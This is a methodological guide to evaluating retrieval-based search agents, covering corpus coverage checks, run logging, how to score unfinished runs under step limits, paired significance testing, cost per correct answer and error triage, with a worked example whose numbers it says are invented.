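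### Checking that the documents contain the answers

Many experiments on search agents use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that it lacked 295,331 of the documents that annotators had marked as evidence in three sets of multi-hop questions. For 3,321 of the 9,000 questions they used for training, no agent could retrieve all the marked evidence from this copy.

The gap is easy to overlook because models can answer from memory. During training, one agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, and 831 of them correctly on every attempt.

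Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents. An agent trained on the repaired collection averaged 49.5% exact match on five question sets when it searched that collection, and 39.9% when it searched the old one. Search-R1 ranked first of four training methods when the team trained and tested on the repaired collection, but third when they used the old one for both.

You can check your own collection before the test:

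1. When you write each reference answer, note the document and the sentence that support each fact.
2. Look for those sentences in the index rather than in the folder of original files. A scanned page without readable text can be in the folder and still be impossible to find.
3. If a sentence is missing, add the document or move the question to a separate set, where the right reply is "not found".
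4. Give the model the supporting documents directly. If it still answers wrongly, the reference answer may be wrong or the model may be too weak.
5. Ask the model each question without any documents, and mark the ones it gets right from memory.

The second step should compare text as well as titles. Wang and colleagues used titles to match the evidence for their Wikipedia questions to a newer copy of Wikipedia, and dropped the few questions for which no evidence matched. They note that some articles may have changed between the two copies.

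### What to log

| Record for each run | What you can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every query, with the identifiers of its results in order | Whether the search found the evidence, and when |
| Every document the agent opened | Whether it read the evidence or only saw it in a list |
| Number of steps and number of searches | How close the run came to each limit |
| Reason for stopping: answer, step limit, time, context or error | Which runs didn't finish, and why |
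| New, cached and output tokens for every model call | Cost, including rewriting and reranking |
| Start and end time of each call | How long users wait, and for what |
| Final answer and the judge's verdict | Accuracy |

The list of gold documents should not be used during the run. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) logged what their agent searched for and opened, and matched the log to the correct papers only afterward.

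Comparing the logged cost with the provider's bill can also reveal logging errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one leaderboard's logs showed exactly twice the true cost in 70 of 134 runs because they counted the same response in two nested records.

### Scoring runs that don't finish

Benchmarks treat unfinished runs differently. Vuong and colleagues give missing runs and empty answers no credit but keep them in the total. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, counts an agent's timeouts as failures and repeats only runs interrupted by outside faults, such as a failed connection to the model. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, excludes attempts that time out and retries until one finishes. For a search agent, excluding timeouts this way would hide the long runs that a step limit is meant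 to catch.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) scores whatever an agent has produced after five hours. The 3.8% of runs that reached this limit had a mean score of 20.7, against 33.2 for the rest, so excluding them would raise the overall mean by only half a point. Search agents on hard questions reach their limits much more often, so whether to count those runs matters a great deal.

For most purposes, a good rule is to keep every question in the total, grade forced answers like any others, count a missing answer as wrong, and repeat a run only after an outside fault. The rule has to be the same for both methods. When some agents ran out of steps, Wang and colleagues made them answer from their history, which produced an answer in about 93% of cases. They did this because the recovered answers can change which system ranks higher, but they didn't do it for every system, which limits some of their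 comparisons.

A budget can also reverse the ranking of two systems. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that let Qwen3-8B search records of past conversations. HippoRAG behaved like single-shot retrieval, while LiCoMemory often led the model to search several times. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 questions that each system answered correctly with the largest collection.

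| System | Any number of searches | Within 2 searches | Within 3 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 58.15 | 58.15 | 58.15 | 58.15 |
| LiCoMemory | 63.10 | 52.20 | 53.60 | 63.10 |

LiCoMemory does better than the other method if users can wait for five searches, but worse if they can wait for only two. Every column uses the same runs.

Shao and colleagues also tested a higher step limit. They started from 10,000 LiCoMemory runs with Qwen3-8B under a low limit, none of which made more than two searches. They then raised the limit to six steps, repeated the 4,485 runs that had made exactly two searches, and replaced the old results with the new ones.

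| Outcome (% of all runs) | Low step limit | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct within two searches | 61.52 | 52.80 |
| Correct after more than two | 0 | 10.43 |
| Wrong within two searches | 38.48 | 9.55 |
| Wrong after more than two | 0 | 27.22 |

Overall success rose by only 1.71 points, to 63.23%. The share of wrong answers within the budget of two searches fell by 29 points, but the share of runs over that budget rose from 0% to 37.65%, and most of those were wrong too. With Qwen3-235B, the share of correct answers within two searches hardly changed, because the larger model usually stopped on its own.

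The test also shows that you can't measure accuracy under a low step limit by discarding the long runs from a test with a high one. Discarding them leaves 52.80% correct, while running with the low limit gave 61.52%, because an agent that has to stop early can still answer correctly. It is safer to run the test with the low limit, or to force answers from shortened histories, as in the pilot for the step limit.

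### An example with 200 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you have 200 questions whose evidence is in the index. The single-shot system rewrites the question and reranks the results. The agent can make up to eight searches, and its harness returns nothing if the agent reaches that limit.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot right | 118 | 14 | 132 |
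| Single-shot wrong | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The agent answers 74% of the questions correctly and the single-shot system 66%. Thirty of the agent's runs reached the step limit, and all of them count as wrong. Leaving them out would raise its score to 148 out of 170, or 87%, by removing questions that it failed.

The exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the agent's lead. It ignores the 156 questions on which both methods were right or both were wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of the other 44 would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ questions that only the agent got right and $c$ that only the single-shot system got right, the two-sided p-value is

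$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For $b=30$ and $c=14$, $p$ is 0.023, so a split this uneven would be unusual between equally good methods. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(30, 44, 0.5)` gives the same figure.

The p-value doesn't tell you how large the lead is. An approximate 95% interval for it, with $n$ questions, is

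$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

which here runs from 1.6 to 14.4 percentage points. With 44 disagreements, the smallest lead that gives a p-value below 0.05 is 14 questions, or seven points, so a test of this size will often miss smaller differences. At the other extreme, a split of 6 to 0 gives 0.031, and *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns that a significant result can rest on a handful of questions. If you compare several versions of the agent, you also need a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons.

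To get the cost per correct answer, divide the cost of all runs, including the failed ones, by the number of correct answers:

| Method | Correct | Cost per question (cents) | Total cost | Cost per correct answer (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single search | 104 | 0.3 | $0.60 | 0.6 |
| Single-shot with rewriting and reranking | 132 | 0.6 | $1.20 | 0.9 |
| Agent | 148 | 3.0 | $6.00 | 4.1 |

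The cost of each additional correct answer is more useful for choosing between the methods. Rewriting and reranking add 28 correct answers for 60 cents, or about 2 cents each. The agent then adds 16 more for $4.80, or 30 cents each. If you compared the agent only with the plain search, its extra answers would seem to cost about 12 cents each. Leaving aside the longer wait and any harm from wrong answers, the agent is worth using for every question only if a correct answer is worth more than 30 cents to you. If it isn't, you could still send some questions to the agent.

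### Deciding what to change first

You can use the log to sort the agent's 52 errors, first by whether all the evidence appeared in the search results and then by how the run ended. In this example, the search tool returns whole passages, so the agent has read whatever it found.

| What the log shows | Errors | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing, run reached the limit, last three searches found none | 21 | The queries |
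| All evidence found, wrong answer | 13 | The reader: a clean final prompt or a stronger model |
| Evidence missing, agent answered with searches left | 9 | The stopping rule: check each fact before answering |
| All evidence found, run reached the limit without answering | 5 | The stopping rule: force an answer |
| Evidence missing, run reached the limit while still finding some | 4 | The step limit |

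Improving the queries should come first here, because it could correct up to 21 errors, or 10.5 points. Raising the step limit would probably add two points at most and make 26 other runs longer. The reasons for stopping are misleading on their own in this case, because 30 of the 52 failed runs reached the limit but only four of those were still finding evidence.

Before you rewrite the agent's instructions, you can search by hand for a few of the missing documents. If a sensible query finds them, the problem is the agent's queries. If none does, a better retriever is the more promising change. For the 13 reading errors, the earlier check with only the supporting documents shows whether the model can answer. If it can, the clean final prompt is worth trying first. You can test forced answers on the 30 unfinished runs by asking the model to answer from their histories, without any new searches.

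If your search tool shows only titles or snippets, you need another category for evidence that the agent saw but never opened. Li and Zhao gave an agent 540 questions, each asking for one scientific paper. When it searched with the exact question, the right paper never appeared in 333 of its failures. With short keyword queries, that number fell to 64. But failures in which the paper appeared and the agent didn't open it rose from 67 to 277, so accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%.

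They then required the agent to read a candidate paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27.4% more reading calls, but it tried to read the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, as 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. Each version ran only once, so some of those 120 changes were probably random, which is another reason to repeat runs.

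After each change, you can rerun the same 200 questions and build a new paired table comparing the old agent with the new one. Changing one thing at a time lets you see which change helped. You also need some new questions for the final test, because an agent adjusted to fix particular errors will tend to look better on the questions where you found them. Li and Zhao had used 77 of their questions while designing their methods, so they also calculated the results without those questions. The gain from keyword queries fell from 6.85 points to 6.70, so the reuse made little difference in their case.
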